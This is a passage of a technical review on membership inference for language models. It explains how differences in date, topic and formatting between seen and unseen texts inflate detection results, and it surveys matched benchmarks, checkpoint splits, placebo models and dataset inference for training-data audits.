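To measure the shift, researchers need old text that they know the model didn't train on. The Pile's held-out set provides it for the Pythia models. Duan and colleagues took 1,000 members and 1,000 held-out non-members from each of seven Pile sources and tried five membership scores: loss, zlib, Min-K%, a comparison of the text's loss with its loss under a second model, and a comparison of the text's loss with the loss on slightly altered copies. No source except GitHub code gave an AUC above 0.6 with any score or model size.

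They then replaced the held-out Wikipedia pages with pages created from August 2023 onwards, and still took the members from the Pile. These are the AUCs for the largest model, with 12 billion parameters:

| Score | Held-out pages as non-members | Later pages as non-members |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.516 | 0.680 |
| zlib | 0.524 | 0.607 |
| Min-K% | 0.517 | 0.719 |
| Second model | 0.579 | 0.796 |
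| Altered copies | 0.520 | 0.626 |

The model had learned no more about its members than before, so the rise must come from the new set of non-members. For research papers, the AUC also tended to rise as the non-members' dates moved from August 2020 to June 2023. A score that measured only membership would not depend on how long after the cutoff a non-member was written.

Duan and colleagues also, in effect, tested the auditor's procedure directly. They set thresholds that gave a 1% FPR on later text, then applied them to held-out text from the same period as the members. For Wikipedia, the thresholds wrongly flagged 7.5% to 10.3% of the held-out pages as members, depending on the score. This is about the rate the normal model predicts for a shift of one standard deviation.

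With papers from August 2020 as the later text, the thresholds flagged 3.2% to 4.5% of held-out papers, which corresponds to a shift of about half a standard deviation. The held-out papers come from the archive's whole history up to July 2020, so the typical one is probably years older than the August papers. This may explain why the error is so large even though the Pile's papers run up to the month before. The team also downloaded the later papers differently from the Pile's creators, but didn't think this mattered.

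Duan and colleagues couldn't reconstruct the earlier benchmarks exactly, and they left open how much of the high AUCs reported on them came from date alone. They also point out that telling members from later text is a realistic task with practical uses. A text's age is real evidence about membership, but an auditor already knows that the candidate text is old, so a score that only confirms its age adds no further evidence.

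### Guessing membership without the model

A blind classifier gives another way to check a benchmark. If it can separate the members from the non-members, a high AUC on that benchmark is not enough to show that a score detects training. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, tried three simple methods on eight published datasets:

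- **Date detection** finds all the dates mentioned in a text and guesses "member" if the latest is before some limit. It works because authors rarely mention specific dates in the future.
- **Bag-of-words classification** counts the words in each text, ignoring their order, and trains a classifier on the counts. The team trained it on 80% of the texts and tested it on the rest.
- **Rare-word selection** looks for words and phrases of up to five words that are common in members relative to non-members. It picks the one with the best ratio of TPR to FPR, repeats the search, and then guesses "member" for any new text that contains one of its picks.

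On every dataset, at least one of these beat the best result that anyone had reported with access to the model:

| Dataset | Measure | Best published result | Blind result | Blind method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | TPR at 5% FPR | 43.2% | 94.7% | Bag of words |
| BookMIA (book excerpts) | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 | Bag of words |
| Later Wikipedia pages | AUC | 0.796 | 0.799 | Rare words |
| Later research papers | AUC | 0.745 | 0.753 | Bag of words |
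| Papers, all earlier months against one later month | TPR at 1% FPR | 5.9% | 10.6% | Date detection |
| Papers, one month against the next | TPR at 1% FPR | 2.5% | 2.7% | Rare words |
| LAION-MI (image captions) | TPR at 1% FPR | 2.5% | 8.9% | Rare words |
| Project Gutenberg books | TPR at 1% FPR | 18.8% | 55.1% | Rare words |

On WikiMIA, date detection alone had a true positive rate of 52.3%, higher than the best published score. The bag-of-words classifier identified nearly all the members, but it used no model's outputs, so it would presumably flag old pages just as often if no model had trained on them. An auditor who relied on it would report a false positive rate of 5%, when the true rate for old pages the model had not trained on would be closer to 95%.

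Das and colleagues used citations to date the research papers. They guessed that a paper was a member if it cited nothing from 2022 or later, which identified 10.6% of members with no false positives. Even a one-month gap was detectable, since papers from March 2023 were about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain either "GPT-4", which OpenAI released in March, or a marker used in submissions to a conference with a March deadline.

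Six of the eight datasets have members and non-members from different periods. In the other two, the main problem is how the researchers collected the texts. The creators of LAION-MI translated the non-members' captions into English, and the translation software never produced certain characters that appear in some members. Project Gutenberg changed, between the two collections, the format of the notices at the front of its books, including the file extension in a link. Das and colleagues needed only the first 1,000 characters of a book to exploit this. When they used the books' text instead of the formatting, their TPR fell to 16.6%, slightly below the published 18.8%.

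LAION-MI was designed to make member and non-member captions hard to tell apart on average, but a few members could still be identified by their unusual captions. An audit with a low FPR depends on such extremes, so matching the averages of the two sets may do little to protect it.

The comparisons are somewhat uneven, because the bag-of-words classifier learns from labelled texts and Min-K%, which has the best published result on BookMIA, doesn't. Some of the classifier's success on BookMIA came from recognising authors. When no author appeared in both the training and test sets, its AUC fell to 0.803, which is below Min-K%'s 0.880 but still far above chance. A blind classifier's success shows that the dataset can't rule out that a membership score relied on date, but it doesn't prove that the score did.

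In their review of the field, Meeus and colleagues ran a similar test on six datasets, using a random forest that saw only how often each text used common words:

| Dataset | Blind AUC | Some of the most useful words |
|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA, 32-word excerpts | 0.988 | 2014, 2022, 2023 |
| WikiMIA, 128-word excerpts | 0.994 | 2014, 2022, 2023, was |
| BookMIA | 0.937 | didn, wasn, hadn, upon |
| Gutenberg, whole books | 0.997 | gutenberg, ebook, online |
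| Gutenberg, first and last tenths removed | 0.889 | colored, mediæval |
| Research papers | 0.690 | 2007, 2010, prove |
| ArXivMIA (paper abstracts) | 0.596 | training, github |
| StackMIA (questions and answers) | 0.612 | magnetic, people, surface |

Abstracts rarely mention years, but the classifier did better than chance on them because research topics had changed. On BookMIA, it detected differences in how publishers had formatted contractions in the two sets.

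Meeus and colleagues had collected the Gutenberg books and research papers in this table for their own document classifier, and the blind test scored higher than that classifier on both. Matching member and non-member books by year of first publication hadn't been enough, because volunteers had transcribed the books for the website at different times. The original classifier did barely better than chance when the team tried it on research papers from a random split of the Pile.

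The blind test was also run on random splits of seven Pile sources as a control. Its AUC was between 0.48 and 0.55, as expected when only chance separates the two sets. But a strict overlap filter raised the AUC to 0.78 for medical papers and 0.86 for GitHub. The filter had a similar effect on the membership scores that Duan and colleagues tested.

### A benchmark with matched texts

Shi and colleagues (not the group behind WikiMIA) released OLMo-DETECT in October 2026 to test membership scores with as many of these differences removed as possible. They used OLMo 2 because its training data is public, which let them identify text from before the cutoff that the model wasn't trained on. An outside auditor can't do this when the training data is private. OLMo-DETECT covers nine kinds of text from all three stages of training, including web pages, academic papers, code, forum answers and conversations.

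The non-members come from the same sources as the members. Some are from files that the developers had held out, and others are texts that they had not used. Where the developers kept only text above a quality threshold, Shi and colleagues took non-members from just below the threshold and members from just above it. For one set of web pages, the threshold was a score of 0.01811 from an automatic quality rating. The non-members averaged 0.01809 and the members 0.01811. All the non-members also had to pass the overlap filter.

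The team then searched for a set of members to match. A program started with a random selection and made up to ten million attempts to swap one text for another, mostly keeping swaps that lowered this mismatch:

mismatch = JSD + (|μ_M − μ_N| + |σ_M − σ_N|) / σ_N

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how much the word frequencies of the two sets differ, from 0 for identical frequencies to 1 for no words in common. The second term compares the average dates of the members, μ_M, and non-members, μ_N, and the spread of the dates, σ, in each set. This term applies only to text with known dates. The program also accepted some worse swaps early on so that it wouldn't get stuck with a mediocre selection. Each set of members had to contain as many texts as the non-members and almost exactly as many tokens.

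For the academic papers, the average dates ended up one day apart, in December 2022. A bag-of-words classifier had an AUC between 0.48 and 0.52 on each of the nine kinds of text. This is reassuring, but the search had directly reduced differences in word frequency, so the texts were more likely to pass a blind test based only on word counts than any other. A classifier that used word order or meaning might still find a difference. Shi and colleagues say that texts could be matched on more than quality, date and vocabulary, but that each extra condition would leave fewer texts.

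One study tested 15 scores that need no labelled examples on four OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The zlib score, one of the oldest, had the highest average AUC, at 0.68. Min-K% averaged 0.66, the loss 0.65 and Min-K%++ 0.56. The average across all the methods rose from 0.56 for the smallest model to 0.60 for the 13-billion-parameter model, but only to 0.61 for the largest.

Labelled examples didn't help much. The best of the trained classifiers, a logistic regression on features of the token probabilities, also had an AUC of 0.68 when trained on a tenth of the same kind of text. Using five times as many examples added only 0.04 to 0.06. When it was trained on the other eight kinds of text, its AUC fell to 0.61. Another method, MIA-Tuner, which learns a numerical prefix for the model's input, fell from 0.55 to 0.49.

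The drop is even larger at a low false positive rate. At a rate of 5%, the logistic regression found 26% of members when it had trained on the same kind of text and 14% when it hadn't. The zlib score found 28%. An auditor who trains a classifier on Wikipedia pages and uses it on a novel is also applying it to a different kind of text, and the known non-members are newer than the known members, which adds another problem.

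### When the members no longer match

To see what effect the matching had, Shi and colleagues kept the non-members and replaced the matched members with random ones from the same source, requiring only the same number of texts and tokens. They did this for seven of the nine kinds of text. They left out the other two, both maths problems, because random members were much like the matched ones.

The model had trained on the old members and the new ones, so a change in AUC should come mostly from differences between the texts. Across all methods and kinds of text, the changes ranged from −0.31 to +0.42. Every method changed significantly on at least three of the seven. The academic papers and the web pages about mathematics show how little the direction depends on the text alone:

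| Score | Change for academic papers | Change for web pages about maths |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | +0.22 | +0.29 |
| Min-K% | +0.21 | +0.23 |
| zlib | −0.20 | −0.31 |
| ReCaLL | +0.24 | +0.04 |
| EM-MIA | −0.17 | +0.42 |

Only part of this comes from date. The random web pages about maths were about eight years older than the non-members, but their vocabulary was also much less similar. The random code differed in quality, and some of the random conversations were in different languages. The academic papers come closest to a change in date alone, because their members became nearly nine years older on average while the difference in vocabulary barely grew.

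On the matched papers, the better methods averaged an AUC of 0.50, which is no better than guessing. Using older members raised the AUC of the loss by 0.22. In a benchmark that didn't match dates, this increase would look like evidence that the loss can detect membership.

The zlib score moved in the opposite direction from the loss on the same papers. An auditor who used recent papers to set a threshold for the loss would probably set it too low for old papers and flag too many of them as members. With the zlib score, the auditor would probably set the threshold too high and miss members. No single rule about old text, such as "it always scores higher", would correct both errors.

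### Text that stays detectable

These results do not mean that language models leave no trace of their training data, or that every successful test has only detected dates. In OLMo-DETECT, maths problems from purpose-built collections remained easy to detect after matching. The table gives the average AUC of the eight methods that did best overall:

| Text | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| GSM8K problems with worked examples | 0.90 |
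| GSM8K school maths problems | 0.88 |
| MATH competition problems with worked examples | 0.74 |
| General web pages | 0.62 |
| Maths questions on a public forum | 0.61 |
| Web pages about maths | 0.57 |
| Academic papers | 0.50 |

On the largest model, the zlib score had an AUC of 0.99 for the plain GSM8K problems, while the blind classifier had 0.52. The next version of the model, OLMo 3, was also trained on these problems, and the five best scores again separated members from non-members almost perfectly. This result is encouraging for anyone who wants to know whether a model trained on a set of test questions.

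The subject doesn't explain why the MATH problems were easier to detect, since forum questions and web pages about maths were no easier than other text. Simple repetition doesn't explain it either, since the general web pages appeared in the training data nine times each, on average, and the MATH problems only 1.5 times. But that count may miss reworded versions of a problem, and a model can learn a text from altered copies, as the experiments with Gemma 2 showed.

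## Matching the dates of seen and unseen text

Without non-members from before the cutoff, an outside auditor has to reduce the effect of date or measure it in some other way. The most direct approach is to compare only texts from just before the cutoff with texts from just after it.

### A narrow window around the cutoff

Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. They use it when a fixed limit, rather than chance, decides who gets a treatment. Suppose a welfare programme accepts households with incomes below €20,000. Households on €19,900 and €20,100 should be very similar apart from the programme, so a sudden difference between them is probably its effect. In a training-data audit, date takes the place of income:

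effect of training at the cutoff = (average score just before it) − (average score just after it)

This method works even if unseen text scores differently from year to year, as long as its average score changes smoothly through the cutoff. Suppose the average falls steadily by half a standard deviation over five years, which is less than 0.01 standard deviations a month. A threshold set for a 1% FPR on the comparison texts would then have a true FPR of about 1.02% for articles one month older and 3.4% for articles five years older.

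Meeus, Jain and colleagues (2024) tried this on OpenLLaMA in *Inherent Challenges of Post-Hoc Membership Inference for Large Language Models*, the first version of their review of the field. OpenLLaMA's training data ends in February 2023, so they used research papers from that month as members and papers from March as non-members. In their earlier dataset, the members came from more than ten years of papers. The archive was large enough to allow the narrower window, with 13,155 papers from February and 16,213 from March.

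In the revised experiment, the blind classifier had an AUC of 0.534, down from 0.690 on the earlier papers. With only 400 test papers, chance alone often moves an AUC by 0.03, so this result is compatible with no difference. The membership scores and trained classifiers did no better, with AUCs for whole papers between 0.487 and 0.522. On a random split of papers from the Pile, with Pythia as the model, the same methods had AUCs from 0.485 to 0.554.

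OpenLLaMA's training data is public, so wrongly labelled members probably don't explain the failure. More likely, one paper among a trillion tokens affects the model too little for these methods to detect.

Blind tests by Das, Zhang and Tramèr on papers from the same two months showed that even a one-month difference in date can matter at a low false positive rate.

The date window also has to be narrow on both sides of the cutoff. Duan and colleagues compared members from the archive's whole history with papers from August 2020, the month after the Pile's papers end, and the AUC was 0.723. With non-members from June 2023, it was 0.795. Most of the excess over 0.5 was present with the August 2020 papers because the members were still years older on average. Average 7-gram overlap with the training data was 39.3% for held-out papers, 22.7% for papers from August 2020 and 20.5% for those from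 June 2023. Duan and colleagues doubt that the small drop from 22.7% to 20.5% explains the further rise in AUC.

### Sources collected before the cutoff

Zhang and colleagues, who argue that membership inference can't prove a model was trained on a particular text, have several objections to the narrow window. The most obvious is that it covers only candidates from just before the cutoff. If a newspaper's disputed article is from 2015, testing the model on articles from the cutoff month doesn't help.

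A developer may also have collected a source long before the overall cutoff. Zhang and colleagues give the example of GPT-4, whose stated cutoff was April 2023. OpenAI might have copied the *New York Times* website in 2022, in which case no article from early 2023 would be a member, even if thousands of older ones were. The Pile does have such a gap, since its research papers run to July 2020 but its Wikipedia copy dates from March. An auditor who took July as the cutoff for every source and used Wikipedia pages created in June as members would be comparing two sets of non-members.

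This mistake doesn't produce false accusations, because the later texts still give roughly the right threshold for unseen text of that period, and the candidate fails to clear it. But the auditor would conclude, perhaps wrongly, that the score doesn't work or that the developer left the source out.

The auditor could try to find the source's real collection date by plotting the average score for each month and looking for a sudden fall, but with today's scores the fall would usually be too small to see. If training raises the AUC only to 0.52 and the scores are normally distributed, the fall is about 0.07 standard deviations. The averages for two months with 1,000 texts each would typically differ by about 0.045 standard deviations by chance. A larger fall could also come from a change in the news, as in early 2020.

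Zhang and colleagues also expect a test on recent text to be weak even when the dates of seen and unseen text match. Models tend to memorise text best when other sites have copied it, and copying takes time. An article published three weeks before the cutoff may be in the training data once, while one from ten years earlier may be there dozens of times. A true positive rate measured on recent text will probably underestimate the rate for old, widely copied text.

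Zhang and colleagues report that OpenAI has acknowledged that training data can include some text from after the official cutoff. Leaving a gap of a few months after the stated date protects against this but widens the window. If scores drift as slowly as in the example above, a six-month separation raises the true FPR only from 1% to about 1.1%. A major event within those six months could raise it much more.

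The method also needs a source that constantly publishes a lot of similar text. Meeus and colleagues think news articles would work but crime novels would be difficult.

### Two versions of the same article

Wikipedia keeps every version of its pages, so texts on the same subject can be compared across dates. Hallinan and colleagues used this to build a benchmark called WikiMIA-24 Hard. They looked for articles whose opening summary had changed between the end of 2016 and 2024 or later, and they treated the 2016 summary as a member and the latest one as a non-member. The two summaries must differ by a minimum number of edits, so that there is something to detect, and their lengths must be within 20% of each other.

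They also tested the same methods on WikiMIA-24, where the old and new texts are about different subjects. These are some of the AUCs, where "coverage" is their own method, which needs only generated text:

| Model | Score | Different subjects | Same articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | Loss | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| LLaMA-65B | Min-K% | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| LLaMA-65B | Coverage | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Coverage | 0.68 | 0.58 |
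| GPT-4 | Coverage | 0.84 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o | Coverage | 0.83 | 0.55 |

GPT-4 and GPT-4o look much easier to audit than GPT-3.5 on the unpaired benchmark, but slightly harder on the paired one. An auditor who chose a method for GPT-4 because of the 0.84 score would have been badly misled.

Hallinan and colleagues suggest that newer models have become more resistant to membership inference. The dates in the benchmark could also explain this apparent resistance. GPT-4o has a training cutoff in late 2023, so it probably trained on Wikipedia pages from that year as well as older copies. A page from 2023 may be much closer to the 2024 version than to the 2016 one. The 2024 version, labelled a non-member, would then be a light revision of text in the training data, while the 2016 version, labelled a member, may have made up little of that data.

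Results for Qwen2-7B, an open model from 2024, fit this explanation. *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (Yin, Morris and colleagues, 2026) reports AUCs on WikiMIA-24 Hard of 0.457 for the loss, 0.445 for zlib and 0.454 for Min-K%. All three rank the newer version as slightly more member-like.

Their own method did better, with an AUC of 0.606. It gives the model the opening of each candidate, rewards the model during further training for continuations that resemble the real ending or one of several decoy endings, and then measures how well the model reproduces the real one. The idea is that extra training should bring back memorised text more easily than it teaches new text. On research papers, the same method reached 0.924, but the members came from OLMo 3's training data and the non-members were later papers. Paraphrasing the papers lowered the AUC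 only to 0.903. This could be because the model remembers the papers' content without their wording, but a difference in topics between old and new papers would also survive paraphrasing. On these papers, loss had an AUC of 0.711 and zlib 0.423. The two scores also moved in opposite directions when OLMo-DETECT's academic papers became older.

A better pairing would take the last version before the cutoff and the first substantially different one after it. Few articles change that much in a few months, so the sample would shrink. Pairing also doesn't remove every sign of date, since the newer summary may mention a recent death or election. Most candidate texts can't be paired because they exist in only one version. Newspapers, for example, rarely rewrite old articles.

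### Selecting texts after collection

Another option is to collect old and new texts and then keep only those that look alike. In *Nob-MIAs*, Eichler, Champeil and colleagues (2024) tested two ways to do this on Project Gutenberg books. They began with 7,300 likely members and 2,400 books that the site had added later, all first published between 1850 and 1910. They also removed the notices at the front that had distinguished members from non-members in earlier versions of this dataset. A blind classifier still had an AUC of 0.84 on a random sample.

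Their first method matches n-gram overlap. It takes a random set of members and measures how much each one overlaps with the remaining members. It then adds non-members one at a time, always choosing the book that brings the two overlap distributions closest together. The largest gap between the cumulative distributions fell from 0.222 to 0.034, an almost perfect match. The blind AUC fell only from 0.84 to 0.82, so the classifier was evidently using something other than total overlap.

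The second method goes after the classifier itself:

1. Train a blind classifier on a random sample of members and non-members.
2. Apply it to the remaining texts, which gives each one a probability P of being a member.
3. Keep the members and non-members for which |P − 0.5| is smallest.
4. Train a new blind classifier on the texts that are left, to check whether it can still separate them.

The new classifier's AUC was 0.58, and at a false positive rate of 10% it found 20% of members, down from 63%. Most membership scores stayed fairly close to chance on these books. The exception was a combination of 52 scores with weights learned from labelled books, which had an AUC of 0.670 on Pythia and 0.634 on OpenLLaMA, where it had been 0.740 before the selection.

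Some of what remains may be memorisation, since both figures are above the blind score of 0.58. But Min-K% on Pythia rose instead, from 0.544 on the random sample to 0.665 on the selected one. A rise of that size would be surprising if selection only removed differences unrelated to training. Selection may have introduced a new difference that word counts don't capture, although random variation between samples could also explain part of the rise.

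A bachelor's thesis on Java code shows why the fourth step is essential. *Evaluating SURP MIA performance on code samples* (Jónsson, 2026) used 100,000 files, half of them exact matches with the training data of two code models and half with no close match in it. A blind classifier had an AUC of 0.91. Jónsson then kept only files for which P was between 0.4 and 0.6. The original classifier's AUC on these files was 0.52, close to chance, but a newly trained classifier reached 0.66. Narrowing the range to 0.45–0.55 barely helped.

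Jónsson also tried keeping only the files that the classifier had got wrong. The original classifier's AUC on those files was 0.22, and a new classifier scored 0.87. The remaining members were those that looked like non-members, and vice versa, so a classifier could still separate the two groups easily once it learned the reversed pattern.

None of the membership scores beat the blind classifier on the selected files:

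| Files | Number | Blind AUC | AUCs of membership scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before selection | 50,000 | 0.91 | 0.64 to 0.70 |
| P between 0.4 and 0.6 | 6,176 | 0.65 to 0.67 | 0.58 to 0.63 |

Selection also discards many texts. The Java set shrank by almost 90%, and the procedure of Eichler and colleagues keeps at most a quarter of the members and non-members it is given. A novelist with few later books cannot lose that many. An auditor who uses selected texts to set a threshold must also check that the candidate would have passed the selection. For example, an article about the 2012 election, full of names and dates from that year, is easy to recognise as old, so no later article that passes the selection will be a fair comparison for it.

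### Text that the model has not reached yet

Auditors can avoid the problem completely with some open models. The developers of these models shuffle the training data before training and save copies of the model, called checkpoints, along the way. At any checkpoint in the first pass through the data, the model has not yet seen the remaining texts. Because the order is random, those texts have the same mix of dates, subjects and formats as the ones it has already seen.

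In *CheckMIABench*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied this to Pythia and OLMo. For Pythia, they used the checkpoint after 97,000 training steps, about 98% of the way through the first pass over the training data. They drew members from text the model was trained on before that checkpoint and non-members from text used in the next 1,500 steps. For OLMo-7B, they used the checkpoint at step 400,000.

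They checked the split with several blind classifiers, including some that used numerical representations of meaning as well as word counts. The AUCs were between 0.490 and 0.505, so the two sets were as similar as expected from a random split. Six membership scores had AUCs between 0.487 and 0.513 on Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. At an FPR of 1%, the scores identified between 0.6% and 2.5% of members, with the highest rate on the smallest model. On OLMo-7B, the best AUC was 0.521. None of these AUCs differed significantly from guessing.

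With checkpoints, duplicate removal affects members and non-members alike, because the developer removes duplicates from the whole collection before shuffling it. This is an advantage over a held-out set with an overlap filter. Wang and colleagues point out that removing non-members that resemble the training data, as MIMIR does, changes only the non-members.

Kim and colleagues used the same idea for OLMoMIA, the benchmark on which they tested EM-MIA. Its members come from before training step 100,000 and its non-members from steps 400,000 to 500,000. It has a random version, versions built from clusters, and mixed versions that pair random members with hard non-members or hard members with random non-members. Wang and colleagues note that Kim and colleagues did not check their sets with blind classifiers. They also say that OLMo's first pass ended at about step 452,000. After that, the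 model trains on texts it has already seen, so some of the later non-members may be members unless Kim and colleagues removed the repeats. Shi and colleagues, who built OLMo-DETECT, add that OLMoMIA matches texts by meaning, whereas most scores respond to exact wording.

An outsider can't do any of this with a closed model, because it requires the training data, the checkpoints and the exact order in which the model was trained on every text. Even Llama and Qwen, whose weights are free to download, are released without these.

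Auditors can still use checkpoint tests to decide which scores are worth trying. Zhang and colleagues object that error rates from an open model apply only to that model and its data. Shi and colleagues offer some evidence that results carry over, at least between similar models. They tested five scores on three small models from other developers that had trained on some of the same web text as OLMo 2. Every AUC was within 0.04 of the figure for an OLMo 2 model of similar size. These results give some reassurance about which scores work, but little evidence about a commercial model hundreds of times larger with unknown training data.

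### Placebo models

An auditor who can't match the dates can try to measure how much difference they make. One way is to repeat the comparison on an older model that trained on neither set of texts. Any gap between the two sets under that model must come from the texts themselves.

Suppose the known members date from 2022, the later articles from 2026, and the older model's training data ends in 2020:

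| | Known members | Later articles | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audited model | −2.4 | −3.0 | 0.6 |
| Older model | −3.1 | −3.4 | 0.3 |

Subtracting the second gap from the first leaves 0.3 as the estimated effect of training, assuming that date affects both models equally. The raw gaps may not be comparable, because the models divide text into different tokens and their scores vary by different amounts. Dividing each gap by the standard deviation of that model's scores on the later articles would make them more comparable.

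The assumption about date is the weak point because the audited model's training data covers the events of 2022 and the older model's does not. The older model's gap therefore leaves out the effect of familiarity with those events. A large gap under the older model is a clear sign that the two sets differ, but a small gap doesn't show that the comparison is safe. The best choice is probably the newest model whose training data ends before the known members begin, though that data will still include nothing from their period.

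The older model must also predate the texts. Pythia, with training data from 2020, could be used for articles from 2022 but not for a novel from 1995, because no language model predates it.

Published audits do not seem to have used an older model in this way. The closest example, *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024), keeps the same model and changes the texts. It treats Wikipedia pages from the Pile's held-out set as the suspected training data and compares them with pages from after 2023. Pythia had trained on neither set, so a sound test should have found no difference, but Min-K% and similar scores separated the two. Unlike a test with an older model, this one captures the model's familiarity with the period, because the held-out pages are unseen but come from years that its training data covers. It therefore measures the right quantity, but it works only for a model whose developer has released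 a held-out set.

Some membership scores subtract a second model's loss on each text, but this may not correct for differences in date. In the Wikipedia experiment by Duan and colleagues, using later pages as non-members improved this score's results more than any other score's. They had not chosen the second model for having seen neither the members nor the non-members. If it had trained on newer text, subtracting its loss would have widened the gap between old and new pages.

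## Auditing a whole collection instead of one text

A score that barely beats guessing on a single text can still be useful to a publisher with a large archive or an author with many books. If training raises scores even slightly, the average over thousands of texts may show it.

Suppose training on an article raises its score by 0.1 standard deviations on average, which gives an AUC of about 0.53. An auditor compares the average score of n articles from the archive with the average for n articles that the model hasn't seen. If the scores are independent, the standard error of the difference, in standard deviations of a single score, is

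SE = √(2/n)

With 100 articles in each set, the standard error is 0.14, which is larger than the effect. With 10,000, it falls to 0.014, one-seventh of the effect.

Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, measured how much this helps on a random split of the Pile. They used 1,000 known members and 1,000 known non-members to learn how to combine ten membership scores, then pooled the results over longer and longer stretches of text. These are the AUCs for Pythia-6.9B:

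| Unit | Research papers | Hacker News | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Paragraph | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Document | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Collection of 500 documents | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.84 |

Results for collections of a few dozen papers were still little better than chance. The results in the last row are also less certain than they look, because the Pile has only about 4,800 unseen research papers, so the 1,000 unseen collections in the test reused the same papers many times, and because the margin for Hacker News is ±0.34.

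### A bias that does not average out

The same arithmetic applies whatever causes the difference. Suppose the model trained on none of the archive, but old articles score slightly higher than later ones because of their age. The table gives the chance that a test at the 5% level will wrongly report training:

| Texts in each set | Old text scores 0.02 standard deviations higher | Old text scores 0.1 standard deviations higher |
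|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7% | 17% |
| 1,000 | 12% | 72% |
| 10,000 | 41% | over 99.9% |
| 100,000 | 99.8% | over 99.9% |

Adding texts shrinks the standard error but does not reduce the bias. With 10,000 texts and a bias of 0.1, a typical p-value would be below one in a trillion, but this would be evidence only that old and new articles differ. Few blind tests could detect a bias of 0.02, which corresponds to an AUC of 0.506.

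Passages from the same book are also not independent, since they share a subject, a style and a cast of characters. If an auditor takes m passages from each book and the scores of two passages from the same book have a correlation of r, then n passages are worth only

n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent ones. With 200 passages from each of ten novels and a correlation of 0.05, the 2,000 passages are worth about 183. A test that treated them as 2,000 independent texts would make the standard error less than a third of its true size.

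### Dataset inference

*LLM Dataset Inference* turns this kind of averaging into a formal test of whether a model trained on a collection. The rights holder provides a suspect set, such as passages from published books, and a held-out set from the same distribution that the developer can't have seen. The test then works as follows:

1. Divide each set at random into halves A and B.
2. Compute 52 membership scores for every text in the A halves. They include perplexity, the zlib score, Min-K%, and comparisons with altered copies of the text or with other models.
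3. Put the scores on a common scale, remove outliers, and fit a linear regression that tries to output 0 for suspect texts and 1 for held-out texts. This gives each score a weight.
4. Apply the same weights to up to 1,000 texts from each B half.
5. Use a one-sided t-test to check whether the suspect texts have a lower average output than the held-out ones.
6. Repeat with ten random divisions and combine the p-values.

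The regression is needed because no single score works on every source. On the Pile, a score that did well on one source could do worse than guessing on another.

The researchers tested Pythia-12B on 20 sources from the Pile, with the training split as the suspect set and the validation split as the held-out set. They counted a p-value below 0.1 as evidence of training. The p-value was 0.01 for one source and below 0.001 for the other 19. About 100 texts were enough for more than half of the sources. To check for false positives, they split the validation set in two and treated one part as the suspect set. The p-values were 0.58 for one source and at least 0.98 for the rest.

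Those high values owe something to how the test combines its ten results:

combined p = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₁₀)

Ten p-values of 0.5 combine to 0.999, and ten of 0.01 combine to 0.096, just under the threshold. The test is therefore cautious, which favors the accused developer. But the false-positive check used half as many texts as the main test, and finding no false positives among 20 sources is compatible with a true rate as high as 14%. The researchers tried several ways of handling outliers, and some gave false positives on one or two sources. An auditor should therefore settle such details before seeing any results.

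### An author's later work as the held-out set

The test depends on the held-out texts coming from the same distribution as the suspect texts. *LLM Dataset Inference* suggests using unpublished drafts, but an abandoned draft may be worse than the final version. A published book also has reviews and quotations online that the developer can collect, while an unpublished draft does not. Most authors have kept few suitable drafts, so the obvious substitute is the books they wrote after the model's training cutoff.

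Suppose a novelist's suspect set is a detective series from the 2010s and the held-out set is a book from 2026 with a new detective. The model's training data probably includes text about the old series, and it includes nothing about the new characters. The regression in step 3 then combines 52 scores in the way that best separates the old books from the new one, whatever the cause of the difference. The B halves contain the same differences in period and plot, so testing on them confirms the result.

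Dataset inference can falsely detect training even when a collection is split at random. Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*, shuffled 1,400 posts by one blogger before dividing them, so the sets didn't differ systematically in date. They fine-tuned a Pythia model on some of the posts and ran dataset inference on others it hadn't seen. The test wrongly indicated training every time, with a p-value of 0.002 when they took five passages from each post and below 0.001 when they took ten or more.

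Zhao and colleagues (not the group that worked on false discovery rates) blame small differences in topic between posts. They are probably right, but a random split should produce such differences no more often than the p-value allows for. The more likely fault is that the t-test treated passages as independent when many came from the same post. Averaging the scores within each post and counting posts instead of passages should remove much of the problem, though it would not remove a difference in date.

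Benchmarks have caused similar errors. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, ran dataset inference on three OLMo 2 models, using the training questions from two benchmarks, MMLU and DROP, as suspect sets and the test questions as held-out sets. They report that the models had trained on neither, yet dataset inference flagged the training questions as training data in all six cases. If two parts of one benchmark can differ enough to cause a false positive, an author's books from different decades surely can too. Different kinds of text differ even more. In *WildTrace* (2026), a membership score separated unseen maths problems from unseen general questions with an AUC of 0.95.

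### Generating the held-out set

Zhao and colleagues' remedy is to have a language model write the held-out set, imitating the suspect texts themselves. No later work is needed, and both sets concern the same subjects and period. The generation works as follows:

1. Cut the documents into snippets of at most 64 tokens, shuffle them, and divide them into two groups.
2. Fine-tune a generator, here Llama 3 8B, on the first group.
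3. Split each snippet in the second group into a beginning and an ending.
4. Have the generator write a new ending for each beginning. The real endings become the suspect set and the generated ones the held-out set.

Using short snippets with shared beginnings makes the synthetic text harder to tell from the real text. When GPT-4 paraphrased the blog posts instead, a small classifier could tell real from synthetic with an AUC of 0.99, partly because GPT-4 used words like "remarkable" and "moreover" so often. With generated endings, the AUC was 0.52, close to chance.

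Even that small difference was enough to ruin the ordinary test, which reported training for seen and unseen posts alike. So Zhao and colleagues add a correction. They train one classifier to separate real from synthetic endings using the text alone, and a second that also gets membership scores from the audited model. Each outputs a number c between 0 for real and 1 for synthetic. For every pair of endings they compute

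gain = [c₂(synthetic) − c₂(real)] − [c₁(synthetic) − c₁(real)]

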